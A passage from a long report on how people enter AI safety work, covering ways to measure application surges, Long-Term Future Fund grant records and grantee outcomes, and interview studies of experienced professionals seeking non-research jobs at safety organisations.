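A warning could also discourage people from taking some safety jobs. Someone who believed Coxon might decide to work on safety but refuse to do it at an AI company. Applications to Anthropic's safety team could then fall while applications to independent institutes rose, and a combined count might show no change.

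An audience of 100 million is weak evidence of how many people will act. If one reader in a million applied for a safety fellowship, there would be 100 extra applicants, a large number for a field of one or two thousand people. But MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme, so even if all 100 applied there, they would add less than 5%. Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, equivalent to nearly 9% a month, so ordinary growth could easily hide the effect of Coxon's posts.

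The MATS total for summer 2026 can't measure a response to any of that summer's events, because the programme began in June. It could be a baseline for later rounds. Weekly sign-ups for an introductory course would be better evidence, as long as the course accepts people all year round. When there is a fixed deadline, most people apply in the last few days regardless of the news.

### How to measure a shock effect

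A convincing test would check whether the number of people moving into AI safety changed abruptly at the date of the event, whether it changed more than in a comparison group, and whether those who moved were still in the field a year later.

The break has to stand out from normal variation. If a course averages 100 applications a week and people apply independently, roughly 95% of weeks will have between 80 and 120. A count of 110 in the week after a new model comes out would be within the normal range, but 180 would be hard to dismiss. The analyst should also choose the event before looking at the figures. If twelve notable AI events are spread over a year, the fortnights after them cover 24 of the 52 weeks, so a jump with an unrelated cause has a 46% chance of seeming to follow one of them.

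A comparison group shows what would probably have happened anyway. Let A₀ and A₁ be the applications to a safety course in the month before and the month after an event, and let C₀ and C₁ be the same figures for an ordinary machine-learning course. The estimated effect is:

effect = A₁ − A₀ × (C₁ / C₀)

Suppose applications to the safety course rise from 400 to 700, while those to the machine-learning course rise by 30%, from 1,000 to 1,300. General interest in AI would have raised applications to the safety course by the same 30%, to 520, so the event accounts for about 180 of the 300 extra applications.

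The best comparison group depends on the trigger. A sudden advance in AI may send people to both courses, in which case the calculation would remove some of the effect it is meant to measure. For the unit distance result, one could instead compare mathematicians in areas where AI had already solved a famous problem with those in areas where it hadn't. Litt wrote that AI had so far had minimal effect on his area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry. Tsimerman works in the same area, so even this comparison would place someone who did switch in the group supposedly little affected by AI.

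The question of whether the event created Tsimerman's concern or only affected when he moved also applies to the whole group. If 180 more people than expected apply in the first month, but 150 fewer than expected apply over the next six months, the event added only 30 applicants and mostly brought forward decisions that people would have made anyway. An analyst who counted only the first month would overstate the effect sixfold.

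People who act on a sudden fright may also lose interest. If 30% of ordinary applicants are working on AI safety a year later, 156 of the 520 applicants expected without the event would be. If 175 of the actual 700 are in the field after a year, the event has added 19 people, about a tenth of the 180 extra applicants. Even that assumes the course could expand. If it had a fixed number of places, some of the newcomers would only have displaced other people.

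Neither publication study meets this test. Silva found a rise but gives no exact date for it and had no way to tell who stayed. Lu and colleagues could follow people from year to year, but they didn't look at safety, and their estimate of who moved leaves out any effect common to everyone. Vael Gates's follow-up of AI researchers came close to checking retention, but it had no comparison group.

Course providers and fellowships could run most of the test from their own records if they kept the date of every application and asked each applicant when they had first considered the field. They would have to include the people they rejected, because some of them will have entered the field another way. For anyone who applied after Coxon's resignation, the one-year check is due in September 2027.

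## Grant records and personal accounts of entry through independent research

Course and fellowship records miss people who start out alone. But many of them eventually apply for grants, and their applications give funders a dated record of who they were and what they planned to do.

Until August 2026, the best-known place for independent researchers to apply for funding was the Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026), the announcement of the fund's successor, reports that it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $42,000. The money also went to small organisations, training camps, a YouTube channel and people working on other risks.

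### From reading to a grant

John Wentworth took this route and describes it in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29 and expected to make about $90,000 that year while working on whatever he thought most important.

Wentworth suggests that newcomers begin by reading to learn what others have tried and enough jargon to be understood. They should then ask themselves two questions inspired by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to question colleagues at lunch: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? Wentworth thinks the most common mistake is to have no answer. He also advises people to use knowledge that others in the field lack, because people who look for a new direction with the usual tools tend to find the same obvious one.

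Next they post their ideas publicly, with plenty of examples. Experienced researchers ignore most such posts, so Wentworth suggests messaging them to ask for comments. The grant application then takes about a day. The grant pays for some months of full-time work, and when it runs out the person looks for a job, founds an organisation or applies again.

Applicants without a degree or job title that a funder can go by need the funder to judge their work itself, and public posts make that possible. Wentworth passes on a rough rule from Oliver Habryka, then one of the fund's managers. To get a grant for alignment research, people usually needed a reference from someone the managers trusted, online work that showed they understood the problem, or an application good enough to show this on its own. Few applications were that good and newcomers rarely had references, so Wentworth expected most newcomers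 to rely on their posts.

Knowing the right people also helped, because a post can substitute for a credential only if someone the funder trusts reads it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 for each of three independent researchers, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. He had founded a company with one of them. In the same round, Habryka supported a researcher who had just left a safety organisation, and argued that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust.

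### John Wentworth

Wentworth was a data scientist who wrote about agency on LessWrong in his spare time. Agency here means what makes something pursue goals, and the hard part is describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. He quit his job in late 2018 and tried several things over the next year before settling on research into agency.

In November 2019 the fund gave Wentworth $30,000 to work on a theory of abstraction, which concerns what details of a system one can ignore and still predict its behaviour. In his notes on that round, Habryka cites Wentworth's posts on the AI Alignment Forum as one of the main reasons for the grant, because several leading researchers had replied to them in detail. But Wentworth had also just attended a summer programme at MIRI, where staff liked his ideas, and several researchers had vouched for him, so his case can't show whether the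 posts alone would have been enough.

The later grants gave him more freedom. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) records $35,000 for him to test the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that very different minds will settle on the same high-level concepts. The fund's *December 2021* (2021) records $50,000 for six months of research on anything he chose. A private donor paid for the second grant because such open-ended work might have fallen outside what the fund could support.

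The grant record and his own account both date his first grant to late 2019, so he waited about a year for it. A short biography from 2022 seems to put both the summer programme and the grant in 2018, which would mean he went without a salary for a few months at most. He guesses that someone with the same background who already knew where they were heading would need only a few months. He may be right, but he is judging from one success.

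### Alex Turner

Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017, partway through a PhD unrelated to safety, and then began working through mathematics textbooks on his own. He posted reviews of them on LessWrong and asked readers what to study next.

Turner had not yet read any results in AI safety when he saw an internship advertised at CHAI, Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley. The posting asked for a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. He opened a 29-page paper listing open problems, picked the one that interested him most and had an idea for solving it. Then he wrote code and ran experiments to try to prove himself wrong. CHAI took him as an intern for the summer of 2018.

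Turner's supervisor didn't share his view that safety measures for more advanced systems were important. Turner realised that if he did nothing, he would spend another four years on work he no longer believed in. He asked friends, his university's confidential advisers and safety researchers how to handle the conversation, and eventually changed both his topic and his supervisor.

His best-known early idea was to limit an AI system's side effects by penalising it for changing how well it could pursue other goals. He hoped that a system told to make paperclips would then stop at a few thousand. In March 2019 the fund gave him $30,000. He was in the third year of his PhD, supporting himself by teaching, and wanted more time for research. He wasn't independent in the strict sense, since he had a university and a stipend throughout.

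The reasons Habryka gave for the grant, which the Long-Term Future Fund published, were mostly about how Turner worked. He liked that Turner had studied in public, asked for criticism early and started on real problems before finishing the background reading. But he thought the research direction was very unlikely to solve what he saw as the core problems. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the work.

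### A grant from 2025

The fund's database lists a $45,000 grant to Liam Patell in the second quarter of 2025 for three months of independent research on AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, a page that a program checked against a copy of the database. The fund was still paying people to work alone in 2025, on governance as well as technical research. The entry doesn't include Patell's background, the results of the research or whether it led to a job. Wentworth's and Turner's paths are easier to trace because they wrote so much about themselves, which also helped them get funded.

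### Sums, durations and acceptance rates

The fund's grants to researchers ranged from a year's stipend to computing costs. In 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík, who had worked in mathematics and game theory, received $43,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Logan Smith had received $40,000 every six months for two years. In the same period Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical safety project.

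Acceptance rates fell steeply after 2021. The table combines figures from that report, from Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *April 2023*, and, for late 2021, from Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. Desk rejections are made without a full evaluation.

| Period | Grants paid | Average grant | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections | Accepted, all applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 34 | $61,000 | 54% | Not reported |
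| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $37,000 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $38,000 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

The final drop in the acceptance rate came when the fund was short of money and had raised its standards. Applications had grown too little to explain the drop. The 825 in the final row come to 75 a month, up from an average of 69 a month in 2022, according to Bergal (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. Bergal calculated that the standard adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. That alone would lower an acceptance rate of 37% to about 27%, and the managers raised the standard again in 2023 before relaxing it.

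These rates cover every kind of project, and the fund didn't publish a separate rate for independent research. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a lightly fictionalised list of applications that the managers narrowly accepted or refused, includes a request for a six-month stipend to continue independent work on detecting deception.

An acceptance rate also leaves out how much of their own money applicants spend. Suppose 100 people each live on $3,000 a month of savings while they read and write for six months and then wait two months for an answer. Together they spend $2.4 million. If 19 of them get grants, that is about $126,000 of savings per grant, more than three times the average grant. The true figure is probably lower, because many people apply while they still have a job or a student stipend, and some rejected applicants will find other uses for what they learned. Still, much of the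 money behind this route doesn't come from funders.

### What became of the grantees

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what had happened to people funded in the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after they got the money. He deliberately did only a brief search of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, and mostly didn't contact them. He then compared what he found with what he thought the grant should have achieved. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

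| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. If the six grants with unclear outcomes did too, the figure would be 74%. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful grants (41%) than to the share of grants that succeeded. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a funder that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

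The six grants with unknown outcomes are a problem for the method. Sempere had been inclined to treat a lack of visible results as failure until he followed up some of the cases and learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He has kept the individual ratings private because a poor public rating could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, so other people can't check them.

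His categories don't measure entry into the field. One grant rated "as successful as expected" went to a community centre in Moscow, and one rated "more successful" went to Robert Miles, who was already making videos about AI safety. A researcher could also use a grant to write an excellent paper and then leave the field. He also noted that the sample had only one grant for retraining, so it provides almost no evidence about the people who are furthest from their first job.

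He did notice that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do fared significantly better. Under this pattern, people have to show they can do the work, unpaid, before anyone funds them. This protects the funder from bad bets, but anyone who can't afford to work unpaid never gets to apply.

Later evaluations looked at the fund more than at its grantees. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), the charity adviser Giving What We Can examined how the fund chose grants and recommended it to donors, but asked it to reply faster and keep better records of its reasoning. Giving What We Can spent about ten working days on average on each evaluation, including planning, which is far too little time to trace hundreds of people. The fund also commissioned some retrospective work, but one of its managers later said they were unhappy with the results.

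Habryka had expected to do much of the checking when grantees applied for more money. That would cover repeat applicants such as Wentworth but miss everyone who got a job or gave up after one grant. Comparing the sizes of those last two groups would give the route's success rate. The successor fund has promised quarterly reports that include impact assessments, with the first due before the end of 2026.

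### Objections to working alone

Independent researchers have no colleagues nearby to point out mistakes. One researcher who gives newcomers advice on experimental work suspects that most people are more productive in groups, and finds it odd that the field encourages them to work alone. The usual remedy is a shared office. Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, a page on a crowdfunding site, lists one in Serbia, where Chinese and Russian citizens can get visas fairly easily. It has raised about $10,500 to offer safety researchers cheap or free desks. Nobody seems to have compared people who use such offices with people who work at home, though the idea sounds sensible.

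Feedback is harder to arrange than a workspace because experts disagree about what counts as progress. Habryka and the researchers he consulted came to opposite views of the same work by Turner. A beginner whose post gets no replies has even less to go on, since the post may be wrong, dull or unread. A mentor helps, and at least four people had an experienced reader from the start, as a fellow at MATS would. In 2019 Joe Collman got $10,000 for a solo project under the guidance of David Krueger, and researchers at MIRI agreed to assess the work of the three people Zhu had recommended.

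Income has become less secure than it was when Wentworth wrote his guide. He was used to decisions within a month. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former manager, gives a median reply time of 29 days but a mean of 54, so some people waited much longer than most. The fund then stopped making grants in June and July 2025, as announced beforehand in *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July*. When it resumed, it gave priority to registered charities, and in its *Evaluation Process Update*, EA Funds asked individuals to allow extra time.

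A year later the fund closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (Parikh, 2026), the fund's former head explains that he and the other managers had more valuable things to do, and that some of his favorite grants, including some to individuals, were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. He also points out that several other funders now make large numbers of AI safety grants, some of them for career transitions. The closure of one funder should therefore be less disastrous for a researcher.

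Some people start independent research without resigning from their jobs. One commenter on Wentworth's guide started in their spare time and had no gap in employment, but warned that some jobs leave no energy for anything else. Another commenter was already working independently at 50. Wentworth wanted more older entrants because the research draws on broad technical knowledge that takes years to acquire. He thought many postgraduates and adjunct professors would earn more on a grant than at a university. An engineer with a mortgage and a senior salary would give up much more income than they would.

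Limited access to computers and models restricts independent research less than it might seem. Clymer produced a published paper and a benchmark with $1,500. He tested reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and found that they hadn't really learned to check whether an answer followed the instructions. They gave higher scores to answers that sounded like text from the internet. A theorist like Wentworth needs even less equipment. But renting processors doesn't give independent researchers access to a company's unreleased models, and no one has offered them a general solution to that problem.

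Smith and his team used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Anthropic published similar work at about the same time. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote up the grant, counted the two efforts together among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in the field who read a draft objected strongly, arguing that only Anthropic's paper had enough evidence to justify building on the method. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

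If the critic is right, the independent team had a good idea but too little evidence to convince anyone, as one would expect of people with fewer resources. This may not have harmed their careers. Zhang and colleagues say they believe Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders, but they give no names or numbers.

Research can also fail to reach the people who might use it. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already shared their results on LessWrong about steering language models when the fund paid $40,000 to have the work rewritten for academics. By the 2024 report, there were two preprints but, as far as Zhang knew, no formal publication. The managers chose to highlight all of these grants, and they caution that such grants are probably unrepresentative. Nobody has published a count of how much independently funded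 work other researchers go on to use.

### Is the route narrowing?

Fellowships now offer much of what independent researchers lack. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in its busiest year, for projects of every kind, while a forecast for 2026 puts the number of research fellows at about 2,000. Someone in Turner's position today might apply to MATS instead of asking strangers on a forum what to read.

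Applicants to fellowships still need some research to show, so solo work may just come earlier in the route now. Wentworth worked alone, first without pay and then on a grant, whereas a newcomer in 2026 might work alone unpaid for a few months and then apply for a fellowship. This is a guess, because neither the fund nor the fellowships have published what share of their applicants had been working alone.

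Individuals can still apply to the new funders. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* accepts their applications at any time and typically pays between $10,000 and $150,000. Lundin is mainly looking for founders, though, because he argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few organisations for them to work in. He also warns that people who can't get money quickly will settle for a PhD or a safer job, but he gives no figures and was asking for donations at the time.

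The fund started with about $1 million, enough for 25 stipends of the size Smith received. Its predecessor was spending that much every month in the spring of 2023. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka recently started, is due to give out $15 to $25 million in its first round. Parikh says that individuals can also apply there, and that most of the old fund's pending applications have been transferred with the applicants' permission. There may well be more money for early projects than before, but no one yet knows how much will reach a beginner with a few good posts.

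Coding agents are most useful to people without a team of engineers, but they could also hurt the same people. They make it easy to produce a paper that looks competent, so funders can learn less about an applicant from such a paper.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 newcomers are good researchers. If 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90 write something convincing, a funder who picks a convincing piece at random has a 47% chance of finding a good researcher. If AI help lets all 10 good researchers and 45 of the others write something convincing, the chance drops to 18%. No funder seems to have published real figures.

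A funder in that position has reason to rely more on references and interviews, so applicants it doesn't know lose the advantage their written work gave them. These applicants could do as Turner did and publish a long series of dated posts in which they ask questions, answer critics and correct their own mistakes. Such a record is harder to fake than a single paper, but it takes much longer to build, which favours people who have savings or a job they can keep.

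## Interviews with experienced professionals and the organisations that hire

A researcher unknown to funders can publish a series of posts for strangers to judge, but someone who has run a hospital's finances for twenty years can't do the same, because the best evidence of that work is usually confidential. In 2026, two people trying to move from management jobs into AI safety published an interview study of how such applicants fare and what employers think of them.

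### Who took part

The first part was about jobs in operations, organisation-building and research management. The interviewers contacted about 20 organisations, mostly in governance and field-building, and twelve replied. The eight interviews in the first part consisted of seven conversations, two with the same person, and one written answer. Four participants said they hired mostly through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. One small research organisation didn't consider itself short of staff and had solved its latest operations problem by hiring through a referral.

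The second part added 18 interviews with experienced professionals and seven with organisation leaders and people who recruit or match candidates. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, and some for more than 30, in areas such as government, law, health care and technology. An average of 15 years is on the border between mid-career and late-career entry. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

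Seven of the 18 had come to feel they couldn't keep up the effort. Five had begun building something of their own, such as a consultancy or a paid service, and three more were considering it. One person applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews and a work trial.

These counts aren't failure rates, partly because most of the 18 came forward in response to the first article. It described the way in as unreliable, so people with a frustrating story had more reason to respond. The interviewers also included both people who had found jobs and people who were still looking, without reporting how many of each. If six had found jobs and none of them was among the seven who were struggling, then 58% of those still looking were struggling (seven of 12), compared with 39% of the whole group (seven of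 18). Still, unlike most evidence about routes, the study includes people who hadn't succeeded.

### How each side misreads the other

Three organisations in the study reported trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. For example, a hospital administrator with 22 years' experience might apply to run operations at a research institute. A health care recruiter could learn a great deal from her job titles, the size of her budget and the names of her referees, but a hiring manager who has only worked in AI safety or effective altruism may have no idea how hard her work was.

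Hiring managers look for evidence that is easier to recognise. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested whether candidates knew the community: which events they had attended, which programmes they had done and which terms they used. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* calls this knowledge "context", and lists concepts, books and people that applicants should know. It describes a skilled newcomer who couldn't understand why Open Philanthropy had rejected their application for a chief of staff job in the first round, but said they understood after going to an effective altruism conference.

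The administrator hasn't been to any such conference, so the hiring manager may conclude that she isn't very worried about AI. The manager would then be confusing her knowledge of the field with her commitment to its aims, which recruiters call "alignment". Employers also disagree about whether commitment or professional skill matters more, so the same application could do well at one institute and badly at another. Some participants in the first part put commitment first because they could teach the rest. Others put skill first and assumed that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and insecurity was committed enough.

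She can easily misread the institute too. Its advertisement may combine several jobs under a title that doesn't exist in health care, and she may take "mission alignment" to mean ordinary enthusiasm. She sensibly tailors her CV to the advertisement, but recruiters have become suspicious of close matches because AI tools can produce them in seconds. One recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. The institute rejects her without giving a reason, so she can't tell whether she lacked a skill, the right vocabulary or luck. Nine candidates in the study said they didn't know which signals counted.

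Stereotypes can make the move into AI safety harder. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field. The commenter replied that public health workers constantly face new problems without enough information or money.

Employers have some reason to distrust an impressive CV. One organisation found that candidates with strong operations records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Work tests avoid much of the confusion, and organisations in the first part relied on them for operations jobs regardless of their views on commitment. But a test has to resemble the job, and one participant in the second part described a test of skills quite different from those in the job description.

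### Hundreds of applicants and too few candidates

One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects job. According to Kairos and Constellation, non-research jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom between zero and five meet the core requirements of strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety and general competence. They say research jobs attract dozens of qualified people.

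Requiring both professional experience and knowledge of AI safety can greatly shrink a large pool of applicants. Suppose 600 people apply, of whom 120 have the right experience and 30 know the field well. If the two are unrelated, about six people will have both. The real number may be lower, because people tend to gain them in different places. Weronika Żurek writes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the market mostly offers "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". But if a new employee could learn enough about the field in a few weeks, the employer could choose from all 120.

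How severe the shortage is therefore depends on how long that learning takes. Several participants in the first part thought a competent senior professional needed only weeks. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and that person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group was sceptical, because they thought people can memorise a few points about each of the field's competing worldviews and wrongly believe they understand them. Someone hired without that understanding might be a fine accountant but a poor choice for promotion to a job that involves strategy.

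Kairos and Constellation make a similar distinction. They think outside experience is usually enough for "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, but that "soft ops", such as running programmes, requires knowing the field well enough to spot good opportunities. The distinction is sensible, although they were launching a training residency for generalists at the time and so had an interest in stressing the need for people with that knowledge. There may not be many hard ops jobs, however. Finance and legal skills each appeared in only 1.2% of the 3,654 postings in an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board.

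Some employers find plenty of good people. One hiring manager in the second part regularly saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked ready for the next stage. A commenter on *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler* reported that their safety organisation had so many qualified candidates that it turned down people who were both exceptionally talented and exceptionally persistent. Employers may disagree partly because they count candidates at different stages of hiring, since a work test can reduce 20 people who look qualified on paper to two.

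Counting applications also overstates the number of people applying. If 50 jobs each attract 600 applications, and each applicant applies for 25 of the jobs, there are only 1,200 applicants. But there may be few suitable openings at any one time. One of the two interviewers checked four job boards over five weeks in 2025 and found 25 jobs that matched his skills.

### What employers advertise and what they can't find

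80,000 Hours' *Survey results* summarises answers from 38 people running leading AI safety organisations. They had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. For policy jobs, one to three years' experience seemed to be plenty. Several respondents thought that, outside technical research, a talented person or someone with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI safety from a BlueDot course or a fellowship.

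This supports the view that newcomers can learn the background quickly. It is less encouraging for a lawyer with fifteen years' experience, who may be competing for the same job against people with three. Even where policy staff are in short supply, the shortage may not extend to senior roles.

The job postings, which cover March 2023 to March 2026, show more demand for experienced managers. Across all postings, 43% listed research skills and 14% listed management skills. But of 349 leadership postings, 52% listed management, 36% operations, 34% policy and 9% research. On paper, someone who has run a large department suits these leadership jobs better than a researcher does.

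The job board's labels may not reflect how employers hire. They show only the main skills for each post, and an organisation can still give a management job to a former researcher, as Christopher Clay expected many to do. The board also misses jobs that employers fill privately. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* includes a guess that 30 to 50% of paid jobs never go through an ordinary open hiring round, and the share may be higher for senior jobs. Postings also don't show how hard a job was to fill or how many years of experience it required.

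The analysis is more useful for spotting neglected specialities. At AI companies, 49% of postings called for information security, more than for software engineering (39%) or research (37%). An experienced security engineer may therefore have more openings there than an experienced researcher.

### Why researchers face a different problem

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described a shortage of senior people that has little to do with employers misreading CVs. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers. An organisation with ten supervisors who can each manage three people can take on only 30 juniors, regardless of how many apply or how much money it has.

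Such organisations want people who need almost no supervision, and they trust most a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate. Ordinary academic references don't help much, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A research applicant therefore needs a record of independent work and a referee the employer knows. An introductory course provides neither, though it may reassure an institute about an operations manager.

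Senior managers from outside the field can't easily relieve the shortage of supervisors either, unless they can judge research. Participants in the first part of the interview study disagreed about how much a research background matters. One thought a strong project manager without one would struggle to manage researchers, while another thought seniority mattered more and that a manager could pick up the background in weeks.

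Experience is becoming more valuable for engineers. The organisations that spoke to MATS found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the generated code is badly designed. Juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. But AI companies mostly choose their own engineers to put safety methods into products, so outsiders have a better chance through research or a speciality such as testing models.

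MATS held fewer interviews about governance. In those, interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know how a government makes policy, and they thought people learn this mainly by working in one. The field is therefore short of government experience, which late entrants could bring, although some people told the public health worker that it was a drawback.

### The price of caution

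Employers fear that a wrong hire will do damage and be hard to undo. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high impact roles* adds that firing someone can worry funders, who may take it as a sign of bad management. For senior jobs, the essay predicts that hiring managers will assume older people are harder to persuade, and so will prefer a less experienced insider to an older professional who might argue with them about which risks matter most. Age-discrimination laws exist partly to stop employers from judging individuals by assumptions like this.

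A grantmaker gave Żurek a better argument for hiring young people. The grantmaker said that initiative and commitment don't depend on experience, so when no candidate has every quality, it is usually safer to hire a committed beginner and let them learn. The grantmaker had also started young, and so had never applied as an experienced professional.

Applications written by AI make careful selection harder. Reading 670 applications takes 56 hours at five minutes each, but less than six hours at 30 seconds each, the time one interviewee reported. A reviewer with 30 seconds per application will probably look for familiar names, which favours insiders even if nobody intends it.

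Applicants reply that vacancies do damage too. *80,000 Hours says we need more people* asks why organisations with money don't create more jobs if the problems are so urgent. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered that they may lack the management capacity to absorb more staff. The author responded that they should then spend more on managers and training. That seems right, although experienced managers are among the hardest people for these organisations to hire. The author also said that technology companies hired fast during the COVID-19 pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit, and expected safety organisations to do the same if AI really is an emergency. But many of the technology companies later laid off large numbers of staff.

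A rough calculation shows when it pays to keep searching. Let L be the cost of a wrong hire, and let p₀ and p₁ be the chances of making one now and after m more months of searching. If each month of vacancy costs V, waiting is worthwhile when:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > m × V

Suppose a hiring round costs $20,000 and a wrong hire costs five times as much, the upper end of one forum commenter's estimate. If four more months of searching would cut the risk of a wrong hire from 30% to 20%, the organisation saves $10,000 on average. Waiting then makes sense only if the vacancy costs less than $2,500 a month, and a good head of operations is surely worth more than that. But if a wrong hire could lose the organisation $1 million in funding, the threshold rises to $25,000 a month. The interviewers didn't collect figures for the cost of a vacancy or a wrong hire, so nobody can say whether the typical employer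 in the study was too cautious.

### A planner, a web designer and a school principal

In 2023 a 57-year-old urban-planning consultant with 30 years of leadership experience could have retired within a year. Instead, conversations with his son about AI worried him enough that he began his first job search since 1994. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours, more than four months of full-time work, on courses, conferences, applications, contract work and about 140 one-to-one conversations. At first he assumed his experience was irrelevant, and he didn't start looking at operations jobs until April 2024.

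He applied for 51 jobs between January 2024 and April 2025 and received 50 rejections. In the meantime he joined a programme for people who wanted to found safety organisations, and then worked unpaid for six months as part-time chief operating officer of a research group he had met there. In June 2025 he became operations director at MATS.

He said his main skills had hardly changed since he started. He had learned the field's language and met people in it, and three of his four references came from work he had done during the search. His experience suggests that employers had been unable to recognise skills he already had, and it fits Herminia Ibarra's account of gradual career change. But he can't tell which of his many activities helped him get hired. Another 57-year-old, who wrote to him after a year of studying and networking full time, was still looking for a job.

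In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, the freelance web designer Emily Marais (2026) describes a faster change of direction. In late 2025, when she was worried about AI's effect on her trade, YouTube recommended a video about a scenario for AI's near future. She took an introductory course on effective altruism and decided to work on AI safety. Over the next six months she redesigned one safety organisation's events page and another's whole website without pay, while treating her paid work "like a side project". By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract.

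Advisers kept telling Marais to write in public, which she thought was a poor use of time for most people outside communications. A hiring manager replied that applicants should instead show they can do the job they want, which usually doesn't involve writing. The 38 leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours strongly recommended publishing, but they counted projects and useful tools as well as essays. That would include Marais's websites, which she hadn't quite finished.

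A third person was principal of a private school in Abu Dhabi from 2012 to 2022, then worked in evaluation and consulting in London. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* reports that he took a career break to move into a full-time AI safety job, which took about a year. He spent roughly 40% of his time on applications and work tests and 20% on unpaid consulting. He and the planner both arrived after long careers, but they could afford long periods with little or no pay.

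### Money, family and place

The planner acknowledges that he had savings, a supportive family and no deadline. Many people his age have dependants and a mortgage. Three professionals in the interview study said they could afford the change but knew others who couldn't. Only three in the study had won transition grants or paid fellowships. Karen Alston, who commented on Marais's essay, said one of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. Alston worried that employers were selecting people who could afford uncertainty. Marais wondered whether this was partly appropriate, since jobs in a field with few donors will stay insecure.

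Experienced professionals can be as short of time as of money. In reply to *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a parent with small children and a demanding job wrote that there was no point in applying if organisations could fill their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges. An eight-hour work test is a minor nuisance to a student, but it may take up all of a working parent's free time for a week or more.

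Where people live also affects which jobs they can get. Some employers expect finalists to spend several days at their office, which can mean getting a visa and taking leave from a job. Governance posts have stricter requirements. Żurek notes that people working on American policy usually have to spend much of their time in Washington, and those working on EU policy in Brussels. Some government jobs also require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, so a civil servant in Nairobi with 25 years' experience may be ineligible despite understanding government very well.

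*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* points out that an attempt that will probably fail can still be rational for someone who places a high value on doing the work personally. Suppose trying costs $60,000 in lost income, and the person would value success at $500,000. The attempt is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 12%. Even if it succeeds, the field may gain close to nothing if the employer would otherwise have hired someone almost as good.

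To make that choice, people need a realistic idea of their chances, and recruiting campaigns rarely give one. In May 2026 a former Google employee appealed to laid-off workers on LinkedIn, and 27 people called within 24 hours, according to *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*. Another commenter on *80,000 Hours says we need more people* compared such appeals to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over town and runs out after 50 customers. The commenter thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should mention that it had only 50 tacos.

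## Trials of entry schemes for people with established careers

Recruiters could approach chosen people directly instead of relying on whoever sees an appeal on LinkedIn. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* sets out a way to do this for mid-career professionals. Organisers would select people by their record, invite them to a short event, and then fund and guide anyone who wanted to move into AI safety.

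### Four steps and their obstacles

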